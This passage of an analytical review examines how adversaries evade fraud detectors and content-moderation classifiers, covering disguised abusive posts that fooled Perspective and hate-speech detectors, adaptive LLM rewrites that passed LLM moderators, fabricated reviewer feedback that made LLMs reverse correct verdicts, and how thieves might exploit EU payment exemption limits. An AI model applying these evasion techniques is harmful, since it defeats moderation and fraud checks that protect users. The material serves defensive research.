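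The simulated attack also favoured the defence because it was close to the imitation frauds, which keep a customer's normal amounts and times but change the recipient. The test was still fairer than the one Dalvi and colleagues gave their adversary-aware spam filter, because the bank in the simulation didn't know the thief's exact strategy. A thief who persuaded customers to pay from their own devices would leave fewer of the traces found in the imitation frauds used to train the detector.

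When the thief knew every detail of both the detector and the defence, the detectors still never flagged a payment. But the thief had fewer safe payments to choose from, and took 18% to 84% less money than without the defence.

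## Experiments on content-moderation classifiers

Someone who posts abuse has more control over a filter's input than a thief who takes over a bank account, who can choose little about a fraudulent payment except its amount and time. The abuser chooses every word of the post, and those words are often the filter's only input. But the post still has to make sense to its audience, which limits how heavily the abuser can disguise it.

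### From a toxicity score to a decision

Perspective, a tool that Google and its affiliate Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores comments for "toxicity". According to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), panels of ten people rated comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and the model learned from their ratings. By the tool's definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains that a score of 0.7 means about seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. The scale measures the probability of toxicity, not its severity (*Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection*, 2018), so a crude insult can score higher than a politely worded threat.

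Hate-speech detectors predict a narrower label, but datasets differ on what counts as hate speech. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, found that detectors trained on one dataset did badly on others, and that most classified merely offensive posts as hateful.

The score alone doesn't decide what happens to a comment. The New York Times, for example, planned to use Perspective to flag abusive comments for its human moderators. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, treats the decision as a comparison of expected costs. If p is the share of people who would call a comment toxic, the costs are:

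- leaving it up: p × (cost of a missed toxic comment)
- removing it: (1 − p) × (cost of a wrongful removal)
- sending it to a person: a fixed cost of review

Suppose a missed toxic comment carries a penalty of 5, a wrongful removal 10 and a review 2. Review then has the lowest expected penalty when p, the probability that the comment is toxic, is between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4 the site should leave the comment up, and above 0.8 it should remove it. If the penalty for a review rises to 3, the review band shrinks to 0.6–0.7, and above about 3.3 it disappears. The first two penalties are value judgements. *How do you feel?* (2023) proposes basing them on users' opinions, and reports a survey of 160 people about correct, incorrect and withheld machine decisions on hate speech.

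### Perspective in 2017 and 2018

In February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and altered the offensive words with misspellings, punctuation or extra spaces. The changes lowered the scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%, although a person could still read the phrases easily.

The researchers saw a score after every attempt and could keep trying until one worked, so the test shows that such alterations existed but doesn't measure how often a random one would succeed. Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings. But an alteration that disguised a word in one phrase usually disguised it in others, so an attacker could build a reusable list.

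Hosseini and colleagues also negated the nine phrases, which made them harmless, but Perspective still gave them toxicity scores between 65% and 84%. In these examples, a disguised insult scored far lower than a plain statement that somebody was not stupid. The 2020 audit *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* traces a related error to the training data, in which most comments that mentioned certain religions, races or genders were toxic, so the model learned to associate the terms themselves with toxicity. It also notes that Perspective had improved a great deal by then.

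Perspective first showed signs of improvement in 2018, when Gröndahl and colleagues re-entered the nine altered phrases. The phrases scored between 0.38 and 0.94, and only one scored below 0.40, the threshold under which Perspective labels a comment unlikely to be toxic. The researchers then tried a stronger disguise, removing the spaces between words and adding one friendly word, and all nine phrases scored below 0.40.

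Eight of those nine scores were between 0.35 and 0.37. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues found that Perspective gave most random or misspelled words a score of 34%. The stronger disguise may therefore have worked by making the text unrecognisable, so that the model gave it a default score.

Perspective has changed again since then. A 2022 paper by its developers, cited in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), presents a multilingual, character-level model. In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins tested the updated tool on a new set of difficult examples and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. In Yadav's 2026 tests, Perspective ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 95% of the time. However, the test comments overlapped with Perspective's training data and were not disguised, so the result doesn't show how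 today's version handles altered posts.

### Seven hate-speech detectors

Gröndahl and colleagues also ran a larger test on seven detectors from earlier research. They altered only the hateful posts and measured each detector's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

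A detector that catches no hateful posts has an F1 score of 0. Two of the detectors read sequences of characters, and the other five read words. The table's last column shows results after the researchers added altered examples to the training data.

| Detector | Unaltered | Misspelled | Word boundaries removed | Common words added | Common words added, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
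| Logistic regression (characters) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Neural network (characters) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network, dataset 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network, dataset 2 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network, dataset 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
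| Logistic regression (words) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Removing the spaces from a post defeated every word-based detector, because the post became one unknown word. Retraining didn't help these detectors, since each altered post was a new unknown word, but it fully restored the character-based ones. Gröndahl and colleagues found that an operator could also delete all spaces before training and testing, which made the attack ineffective and lowered the F1 score on ordinary posts by at most 0.03.

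Retraining restored most of the performance against added words. But the same automatic procedure produced both the new training examples and the test posts, as in Lowd and Meek's retraining test on spam, so the results don't show what happens when a poster switches to a different disguise.

### Innocent words in posts and in spam

Adding common words to a hateful post works the same way as a good word attack on spam. Gröndahl and colleagues added 10 to 50 random common words to each post without using any feedback, which reduced the LSTM's F1 score from 0.70 to 0.27.

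Common words barely affected the word-based logistic regression. It sorted posts into three classes (hateful, offensive and neither), and most of its training posts were offensive. Common words rarely indicate offensive language, so they didn't push hateful posts into that class. An attacker therefore needs words typical of another class that the detector might plausibly assign.

Spam and abusive posts differ in what an adversary can change while still getting the message across to readers. A spam message can carry hundreds of irrelevant words as long as the recipient notices the offer. The tweets in three of the datasets averaged about 20 words, so 50 added words would obscure the original. A spammer can also put the sales pitch in a link or an attachment, whereas the abuse in a post is usually in its words. However, readers who share a poster's views may tolerate misspellings or slang that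 would put off a customer. Other readers will also understand the post and can report it.

Gröndahl and colleagues point out another asymmetry. Adding hateful words to an ordinary post makes it hateful, but adding ordinary words to a hateful post may leave it hateful. This seems to favour a detector in which no word can lower the score, like the non-negative spam filter of Fleshman and colleagues. But such a detector would still make Perspective's mistake on the negated phrases in the 2017 test, because it could not lower the score when a word such as "not" turns an insult into a harmless statement.

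### Language models as moderators

A language model can often recognise an insult despite a misspelling, so the old disguises might no longer work. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoHarmBench* with an attacker that keeps adapting. They collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms that had escaped moderation until users reported them, and sorted them into 229 groups by meaning and disguise.

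In each of twelve rounds, one language model rewrote a group of posts and the moderator under test returned a verdict on each. A second model checked whether the harmful meaning was still recognisable, and a third used the results to suggest a better strategy for the whole group. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and kept its meaning. The table shows the success rates for four of the seven leading models tested and the average for all seven.

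| Moderator | Abuse | Spam | Gambling and fraud | All five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 65.8% | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.4% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3% | 72.4% | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| Average of seven | 62.5% | 78.0% | 89.8% | 80.3% |

Abuse was the hardest category to disguise for most of the models. An insult may lose its force if it becomes too indirect, whereas a gambling advertisement can be worded more freely because it only has to tell readers where to go.

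Groups averaged about 22 posts, so an attacker would need only about 260 verdicts to refine a strategy if every round tested the whole group. The faster attack on Lowd and Meek's spam filters needed more than 3,000 test messages. The rewriting model can already phrase the same thing in many ways, while the simulated spammer had to test words one at a time.

The 80.3% success rate may partly reflect the choice of original posts, which had already got past a platform's filter, so some may have been hard to detect before any rewriting. The figure also depends on a language model's judgement of what people can still understand. In a sample of rewrites that had passed the moderator, people agreed with the model on 83.8% of those it had judged readable. But Jian and colleagues found that the model more often underestimated how harmful a rewrite was, and they consider the success rate conservative.

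Jian and colleagues also trained three smaller models on real moderation data from platforms. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one and rose slightly against the other two. Retraining had worked much better for Gröndahl and colleagues, whose attacker didn't adapt to the new detector.

**Calibration.** A review band works as intended only if the scores mean what they seem to mean. A moderator is well calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 unaltered items, which included requests to chatbots as well as statements like those people post online. All six were overconfident. Hu largely corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds by a constant, fitted separately for each model:

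corrected log-odds = original log-odds / T

The best value of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A score of 0.97 becomes 0.78 with T at 2.7 and 0.60 with T at 9.0. With either correction, a site that removes comments scoring 0.8 or higher would send this comment to review instead of removing it. The order of the scores stays the same, so a site that always reviews a fixed share of comments, starting with the least certain, would still review the same ones.

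Yadav compared 14 newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini 3, on 56 comments. The average gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes ranged from about 5 to 19 percentage points, though 56 comments are too few for a reliable ranking. Yadav also tested an inexpensive commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, using 142,658 comments. When this model scored a comment 0.97, on average only 49% of people had called it toxic. With the values in the earlier example, removing such a comment has an expected loss of 5.1, rather than the 0.3 implied by its score, while a review has a loss of 2.

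This model's confidence was also no better than chance at identifying the comments on which people disagreed most. A review band based on confidence would therefore miss many contested posts, such as sarcastic ones. It worked better to ask the model several narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and count the uncertain answers. But the original confidence better predicted which automatic decisions would have bad consequences. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models of this type, Jev and Laya, on five collections that included 3,689 Bluesky posts. Jev's confidence helped to select posts for review in several settings, although it wasn't consistently calibrated. Laya's was less useful for finding errors.

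**Languages.** Hu tested only English and Jian and colleagues only Chinese, but their tests differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show much about language. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used English texts and 1,500 videos in 12 languages. Errors were generally harder to predict on the videos. For one Gemini model, the chance that a correct verdict ranked above an incorrect one fell from 88% to 68%. But the videos also added images and sound, so the drop may have little to do with language.

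### Sending uncertain posts to people

Several experiments have tested review bands on ordinary posts. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, trained toxicity models on Wikipedia discussions and applied them to comments from about 50 news sites. They let a simulated moderator, who never made mistakes, review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. The accuracy of the combined system is:

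combined accuracy = model accuracy + (share reviewed) × (share of reviewed verdicts that were wrong)

If the model classifies 92% of comments correctly, and moderators review 5% of comments and correct the model's errors on 40% of those, the combined accuracy is 94%. Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing comments for review. The first sent moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores, and the second sent those with scores closest to 0.5. The second method made the combined system better at separating toxic from harmless comments at every review rate they tested. It also often found more errors per review, but this advantage shrank as moderators reviewed a larger share of comments, and eventually the first method found more.

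Hu's results show how much the choice of model matters. The table assumes that people review, without mistakes, the half of items about which the model is least confident. The last column follows from the two error rates.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Error rate, no review | Error rate on the unreviewed half | Share of errors that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
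| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

Reviewing a random half of the posts would catch 50% of errors, so using OLMo's confidence to choose which posts to review helps little. No large platform could have people review half of its posts.

Bachar and colleagues tried to reduce the reviewers' workload by training a second, simpler model to predict when a language model's verdict is wrong. The second model uses the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and any statement that the evidence or the policy is unclear. A cutoff on the gap between GPT-4o mini's two most likely answers sent 331 of about 900 verdicts on the English texts to people, while the second model sent 148.

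The study also reports that costs fell from $132 with the simple cutoff to $38 with the second model, compared with $127 for no review. But its formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it removes the charge for an undetected error and then subtracts the same amount again. On the study's figures, people would have caught about 100 errors with either method. If each caught error counts once, the simple cutoff costs about $219 and the second model about $123. Even the second model barely saved money, because the study assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an error, so review saves money only if more than 64% of the verdicts sent to people are wrong. The reduction in workload doesn't depend on the formula, so it is the more reliable result.

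None of these three experiments included anyone trying to evade the system, and the tests with altered posts didn't include a review band. The results therefore don't show how many altered posts move from "block" to "review" or from "review" to "pass". Few studies test evasion and a review band together. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) observed that research on human-machine moderation mostly focuses on the classifier and rarely looks at the whole workflow.

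Suppose a site removes comments with a Perspective score of 0.8 or more, sends those from 0.4 up to 0.8 to a moderator, and publishes the rest. The table applies these invented cutoffs to the published scores for the nine phrases.

| Phrases and version of Perspective | Removed | Reviewed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2017 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered, 2017 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Negated and harmless, 2017 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
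| Originals, 2018 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Same alterations, 2018 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Stronger disguise, 2018 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The fifth row shows why results for a single cutoff can mislead. With a cutoff at 0.8, six of the nine altered phrases would count as successful evasions, although five of them would have gone to a moderator. Only one would count with a cutoff at 0.5, and the results would omit the extra work the other five create for moderators.

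Moderators' workload doesn't rise steadily as disguises improve. The 2017 alterations sent five of the nine phrases to moderators in 2018, but the stronger disguise sent none. About 2.5% of the news comments that Kivlichan and colleagues used were toxic. At that rate, a site with 100,000 comments a day would get 2,500 toxic ones. If their writers disguised all of them and five in nine landed in the review band, moderators would have about 1,400 more comments to read each day. A team that can review 1% of comments could handle only 1,000. Overload raises the cost of each review, and by Yadav's cost comparison the site should then narrow its review band, which lets more disguised posts through unread. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies this kind of overload, but with ordinary posts.

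Whether moderators catch disguised comments also depends on the order in which they review them. The stronger disguise left eight of the nine phrases with scores between 0.35 and 0.37. A moderator who reads the highest-scoring comments first might never reach them, but one who starts with scores closest to 0.5 would see them early. That second queue would also fill up with harmless text that the model doesn't recognise. The altered phrases from 2017, which scored 0.20 or less, would have ranked low in either queue.

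Jian and colleagues recorded only whether each rewritten post passed the language models' moderation, not how confident the models were. If the models had low confidence in the rewrites they accepted, a review band could catch many of them, since people could still understand most of the posts. If the models were as overconfident as those in Hu's test, few of the rewrites would reach a human reviewer.

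Adversaries can target human review if the model takes reviewers' comments into account. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) gave language models fabricated reviewer feedback after they had judged a post correctly. The feedback led them to reverse their verdicts, clearing hateful posts and flagging harmless ones.

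## What deployed payment systems show

Fraud records from banks and payment companies show how thieves attacked payment checks in daily use, but only where someone detected the fraud. Some checks use a published limit in euros or dollars, and others use a secret risk score. European rules on online payments combine the two.

### When a payment can skip authentication

In the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), customers who pay electronically must normally prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code from their phone. Regulators call this strong customer authentication. It slows purchases, so *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) allows payment providers, such as banks and card issuers, to skip it in some cases.

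One exemption lets a provider skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier online payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The provider can comply by tracking only one of these two limits, and its choice affects how much a thief with stolen card details could spend. The table shows these amounts, assuming the cardholder has just authenticated a payment and the provider skips authentication whenever it can.

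| Counter the provider uses | Payments of €30 | Payments of €1 | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier payments total at most €100 | 4 | 101 | €130 |
| At most five earlier payments | 6 | 6 | €180 |

The second counter allows a slightly larger theft, while the first allows about a hundred tiny payments. In practice, the thief doesn't know how much of the allowance the cardholder has already used. The European Commission also lets providers ask for authentication at any time, so even a €29 payment might trigger it.

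The limits for contactless payments in shops are higher. Each payment can be up to €50, as long as either earlier contactless payments total no more than €150 or there have been no more than five payments in a row. The Commission set lower limits online because it considers a payment slightly riskier when the payer isn't present.

Larger online payments can skip authentication if they meet three conditions:

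- The amount is no higher than a limit of €100, €250 or €500.
- The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than the reference rate for that limit.
- A real-time check finds no abnormal spending or behaviour, unusual device or software, malware, known fraud pattern, abnormal location of the payer or high-risk location of the recipient.

The provider must also combine several factors, including the customer's past spending, into a risk score for each payment. A thief can keep a payment below the published limit, but it still has to pass a score the thief can't see.

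The reference rates come from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017).

| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments over 90 days by the value of all remote payments of the same type. Remote payments are those made online or by other means of distance communication. The European Banking Authority explains in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* that the calculation must include payments of all amounts. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.10% can therefore exempt card payments only up to €100, even if it has had no fraud on payments between €100 and €250.

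Successful fraud can eventually lower the limit. Suppose a provider handles €1 billion in remote card payments per quarter, of which €500,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt payments up to €250. If fraud rises to €700,000 per quarter for two consecutive quarters, the provider has to stop exempting payments above €100 until its rate has been 0.06% or less for a quarter. But a single thief has little reason to hold back, because the limit depends on what all thieves steal from that provider.

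Providers have their own reason to stay below a cutoff, because a provider with a card fraud rate of 0.061% loses an exemption that a competitor with 0.059% keeps. The regulation therefore requires auditors to check the fraud rate calculation.

The EU is preparing to replace the law behind these rules. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, say the compromise text clarifies how the risk-analysis and low-value exemptions apply. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

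### Fraud with and without authentication

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers 2022 to 2024. Payment providers reported €4.2 billion in fraud for 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion and cards for €1.3 billion.

For card payments within the EEA in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without authentication as with it. For payments to merchants whose provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication, the fraud rate was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

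Among credit transfers, authenticated payments had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. According to Vixio's *EU Payment Fraud Data Not Showing Full Story*, the EBA had already seen this in earlier data for remote transfers and asked the industry to explain it. The earlier data covered only 18 of the 30 EEA countries and left out France and Germany.

The EBA and ECB now attribute the pattern to selection. Providers tend to require authentication for larger and riskier transfers, which attract more fraud. Many of the transfers made without authentication are between a customer's own accounts at the same bank, or pass through secure corporate systems. Fraud in those corporate systems is around 0.0001% of the value transferred, a tenth of the rate for all credit transfers.

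A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose thieves attempt fraud on 1% of 100,000 risky payments and on 0.01% of 900,000 safe ones. The provider authenticates only the risky payments and so stops 60% of the fraud attempted on them.

| Payments | Fraud attempts | Successful frauds | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 risky, authenticated | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40% |
| 900,000 safe, not authenticated | 90 | 90 | 0.01% |

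Authentication prevented more than half of all the fraud, yet authenticated payments have 40 times the fraud rate of the others.

Selection also affects the card figures, but it is hard to tell in which direction. If providers authenticate the riskiest card payments, the twofold difference within the EEA understates the benefit of authentication. But unauthenticated payments range from contactless purchases in shops, where fraud is very rare, to online charges that merchants initiate, where fraud is common. The difference therefore can't be used to estimate how much authentication reduces fraud.

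Authentication also does little against thieves who persuade customers to make the payment themselves. The real customer completes the authentication, so the thief doesn't need to keep the payment below an exemption limit. This manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of credit transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% in 2023.

### Do thieves aim for the exemptions?

The table shows fraud rates for remote card payments without authentication in the second half of 2024, based on the EBA and ECB's figures.

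| Reason for skipping authentication | Fraud as a share of payment value |
|---|---|
| Low value (up to €30) | 0.11% |
| Risk analysis | 0.08% |
| Recipient on the customer's trusted list | 0.02% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |
| Secure corporate system | 0.02% |
| Charge initiated by the merchant | 0.12% |
| Other | 0.16% |

Most of these rates are well above the 0.033% rate for all card payments in 2024. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be adapting by targeting commonly used exemptions. The EBA (2025) goes further in its press release about the report, saying that new types of fraud often target exempted payments.

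But the figure of 0.033% includes payments in shops, where only 0.007% of the value was fraudulent. For all remote card payments, with and without authentication, the rate was 0.091%. Low-value payments had slightly more fraud than that, and payments exempted through risk analysis had slightly less. Much of the apparent danger of these two exemptions therefore comes from the payments being remote.

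The trend doesn't suggest that thieves are increasingly exploiting the exemptions either. Between the first half of 2022 and the second half of 2024, the fraud rate for the risk-analysis exemption fell from 0.10% to 0.08%, while the rate for the low-value exemption stayed between 0.09% and 0.12%. These are averages across many providers, so they could hide attacks on a few weak ones.

The contactless exemption also has a published limit, but its fraud rate rounded to 0.00% in five of the six half-years. A thief in a shop needs the card or the cardholder's phone, and can spend at most a few hundred euros before the customer has to authenticate again. Knowing the limit doesn't help a thief much when the possible gain is small and each attempt requires another stolen card.

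The "other" category, which had the highest fraud rate, contains payments that providers classified as outside the scope of the rules. These made up 26% of remote card payments without authentication. The EBA and ECB consider this share high and want to investigate whether providers apply the rules correctly. A payment wrongly put in this category skips authentication without having to meet any of the exemption limits.

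A direct test of authentication's effect would compare fraud rates for payments just below €30 with those just above it. The comparison assumes that the two groups are similar in most other ways, but thieves who know the limit may choose €29 on purpose, which would make the groups differ from the start. Researchers would first need to check whether an unusual number of payments fall just below the limit.

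### Measuring a pile-up below a limit

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must add up the transactions they know one person made on the same day. Splitting a sum to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the money is legal.

Economists call this kind of pile-up "bunching" and have mostly studied it at tax thresholds, but it could also be measured in cash deposits.

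1. Sort the deposits into ranges of equal width, such as $500, and count the deposits in each.
2. Leave out the ranges near the limit and fit a smooth curve to the others.
3. Use the curve to predict how many deposits would fall near the limit if the limit didn't exist.
4. Compare this prediction with the actual count:

relative excess = (actual count − predicted count) / predicted count

Suppose customers make 320 deposits of more than $9,500 and up to $10,000, while the curve predicts 200. The excess is 120 deposits, or 60%. If the curve predicts 180 deposits in the next range up and there are only 110, the shortfall above the limit is 70. The excess and the shortfall don't have to match, since a customer can split one large deposit into several smaller ones.

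The result depends on which curve the researcher fits and how many ranges they leave out. If the pile-up extends into the ranges used to fit the curve, the prediction will be too high and the estimated excess too low.

Even a large excess may have innocent causes:

- People like round numbers, and a deposit of exactly $10,000 doesn't require a report.
- Sellers often set prices just below round numbers, such as $9,995.
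- A shop's insurance may cover only $10,000 in cash, so the owner takes the money to the bank before it reaches that amount.
- A business may have a fixed rule for emptying its tills, or a cash bag that holds only so much.
- Customers may want to avoid paperwork without having anything to hide. Splitting a deposit for this reason can still be illegal, but it isn't evidence of another crime.

Researchers can account for people's habit of choosing round numbers by repeating the calculation at a round amount with no legal significance. If deposits at or just below $8,000 exceed the prediction by 20%, a similar habit might explain 40 of the 120 extra deposits in the example, and the remaining 80 would be a better estimate of the limit's effect. Comparing deposits before and after a change in the limit would be better still, because prices and habits are unlikely to change on the same day as the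 limit.

The method can also miss structuring. Someone who splits $14,000 into two deposits of $7,000 adds nothing to the ranges just below $10,000. Researchers can't measure a pile-up from transaction reports, because deposits below the limit don't trigger a report. They would need the banks' confidential records of smaller deposits.

Missing data also prevents this test on European card fraud. The EBA and ECB give an average of €76 for a fraudulent card payment in 2024, compared with about €36 for card payments in general. They suggest that thieves may keep fraudulent payments small to avoid detection or authentication. The average is above both the €30 and €50 limits, but it gives little indication of how many payments fall below them. An average of €76 could come from 100 payments of €76, or from 80 payments of €25 and 20 of €280. Only the second case would fit widespread use of the low-value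 exemption.

### Card testing

A thief who buys a list of stolen card numbers doesn't know which ones still work. Card testing means trying the numbers, often with small payments, before using the working ones for larger purchases. It is a form of probing, but the thief mainly learns from an approval that the card works. A decline is harder to interpret, since the card may be blocked, the account may be empty, or the payment may have looked suspicious.

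Manipulation of cardholders plays only a small part in remote card fraud, and the EBA and ECB say one possible reason is that fraudsters test large volumes of card numbers. Their figures don't separate test payments from purchases. Stolen card details were behind about 65% of fraudulent remote card payments in 2024, but only 56% of their value. By a rough calculation, the average fraudulent payment with stolen details was about €65, compared with about €76 for remote card fraud overall.

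This average is too high for most of the payments to have been tests of a euro or two, unless thieves followed them with much larger purchases. The figures also cover only payments that went through, so they miss most of the probing when banks are good at stopping it. If a thief tries 1,000 card numbers and banks decline 950 of them, at most 50 payments appear in the figures.

### Retries after a decline

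Records from a payment company can show the failed attempts as well. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Ant International uses to score payments for digital wallets, shopping platforms and merchants. The model reads up to 300 of a user's past payments, including amounts, timing, and details of the card, device and network. The company ranks payments by score and intervenes on the riskiest 0.5%.

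In a system like this, the cutoff can move even if the model stays the same. If thieves flood the system with crude attempts, those attempts fill the top 0.5%, and a subtler fraud that the company would have stopped on a quiet day may get through.

The model first learned from payment histories without fraud labels. It received the older 60% of a history and had to pick the correct summary of what came next. The wrong answers came from users whose payments were similar in number, amount and timing, so the model had to learn finer patterns, such as how often a user switched cards.

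Han and colleagues then looked at how the model had arranged 2,880 histories that people had annotated. Some involved evasion, meaning that users changed cards, devices or timing to get past the risk controls. Others involved account warming, described below, and the rest were legitimate histories that resembled one or the other. On a two-dimensional map of the model's output, the researchers outlined a cluster of 374 histories in which evasion was common. They compared what users inside and outside the cluster did after feedback such as a rejection.

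| | Inside the cluster | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated pairs of feedback and next attempt | 361 | 916 |
| Next attempt at the same merchant | 95.6% | 70.7% |
| Median time to next attempt | 4.8 minutes | 22.8 hours |

In one history from the cluster, the user switched to a new card after the first rejection and changed both card and device after the second. The internet address stayed the same, and the third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first.

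The contrast in the table partly results from how the researchers chose the groups. The model had already placed the 374 histories close together, and the researchers then drew the outline around the densest part of the evasion group. They also left about 190 histories near the cluster out of the comparison, which probably sharpened the difference. The model uses the timing of payments, so it isn't surprising that histories it places close together have similar gaps between attempts.

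The merchant figure is more informative, because the model's inputs didn't show which payments went to the same merchant. But it too depends partly on timing, because a person who tries again within five minutes is probably still trying to buy the same thing, whereas a day later they may be shopping elsewhere.

Neither figure shows that the users were thieves. Han and colleagues put real evasion and legitimate histories that looked like it in the same cluster. An honest customer whose card is declined may well try another at the same checkout. Changing the device as well is more suspicious, but a customer might switch from a phone to a laptop, thinking the phone caused the problem. The researchers themselves added the likely intentions to their example. To establish intent, they would need other evidence, such as complaints from the owners of several cards used in the same series of attempts.

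### Account warming

A thief can also warm an account slowly, making routine-looking payments so that a later fraud seems to fit the account's history. The simulated thief in Paladini and colleagues' poisoning experiment did something similar, starting with payments that matched the victim's habits. Han and colleagues found that warming and similar legitimate histories tended to gather in a different part of their map from the evasion group, though the two overlapped. They don't report how common warming is, and their annotated sample can't show this.

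Another of their results suggests that a payment history does not guarantee safety. In test data from small and medium-sized merchants, only 23% of payments came from users with a history, but those payments carried 86% of the recorded risk. A payment with a history was therefore about 20 times as likely to be recorded as fraudulent as one without. Warming could contribute to this, but so could retries, because each attempt becomes part of the next one's history. Thieves may also have taken over established accounts.

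Warming is hard to recognise while it is happening. A new customer who makes five small purchases before a large one leaves the same record as a thief who does the same, until somebody disputes the last payment. Even then, the earlier purchases might have been genuine, for example if the thief took over the account just before the large payment.

### What undetected fraud hides

Companies discover much of the fraud they missed through chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a dispute. A blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback, so the company may never find out whether it was fraudulent. If the company compares models only by chargebacks, it also can't see how many honest customers each one turned away.

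Han and colleagues avoided part of this problem with small and medium-sized merchants. For eight weeks in 2026, the new model and two others scored payments without intervening, and the company waited to see which payments turned out badly. The riskiest 0.5% of payments, as ranked by the new model, contained 29.8% of the recorded fraud and other risk. The same share ranked by the other two models contained 7.4% and 16.5%. Even with the new model, about 70% of the recorded risk fell outside the payments the company would have acted on.

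In a wider test on about 28.2 million payments, which included periods when the models made real decisions, the new model's chargeback rate was 37.7% lower than the older system's. This is good evidence that the company lost less money on the payments assigned to the new model, but weaker evidence of how much fraud the model would prevent if it handled every payment. The company assigned payments to the models at random. If it did so separately for each attempt, a thief blocked by the new model could try again and be assigned to a weaker one. The loss would then count against the weaker model and make the difference between the models look larger than it was.

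Late reports also affect the results. Of the fraud reports that Ant International had received by late October for payments made in April and May, 66% had arrived within 30 days, 86% within 60 and 94% within 90. The later part of the test with small and medium-sized merchants allowed only 11 to 83 days for reports to arrive, so the recorded losses were incomplete. The missing reports matter less for comparing models if reports arrive equally late for each model. But if one model mostly misses frauds that victims are slow to notice, it will look better than it is until those reports come in.

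Some fraud never enters the records because the cardholder doesn't notice a small charge or doesn't bother to dispute it. Card testing is especially likely to go unrecorded, since a charge of one euro is easy to overlook. Structured cash deposits have no cardholder to report them. A bank that sees few reports of either can't tell from that alone whether its controls are working or criminals have learned to stay below its thresholds.

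## What deployed mail and platform systems show

Outsiders can study spam more easily than payment fraud because spam arrives in ordinary inboxes and recipients can publish it. Fawcett's *"In vivo" Spam Filtering* (2003) used collections published this way to show what filters had to handle in daily use.

### Spam in live inboxes

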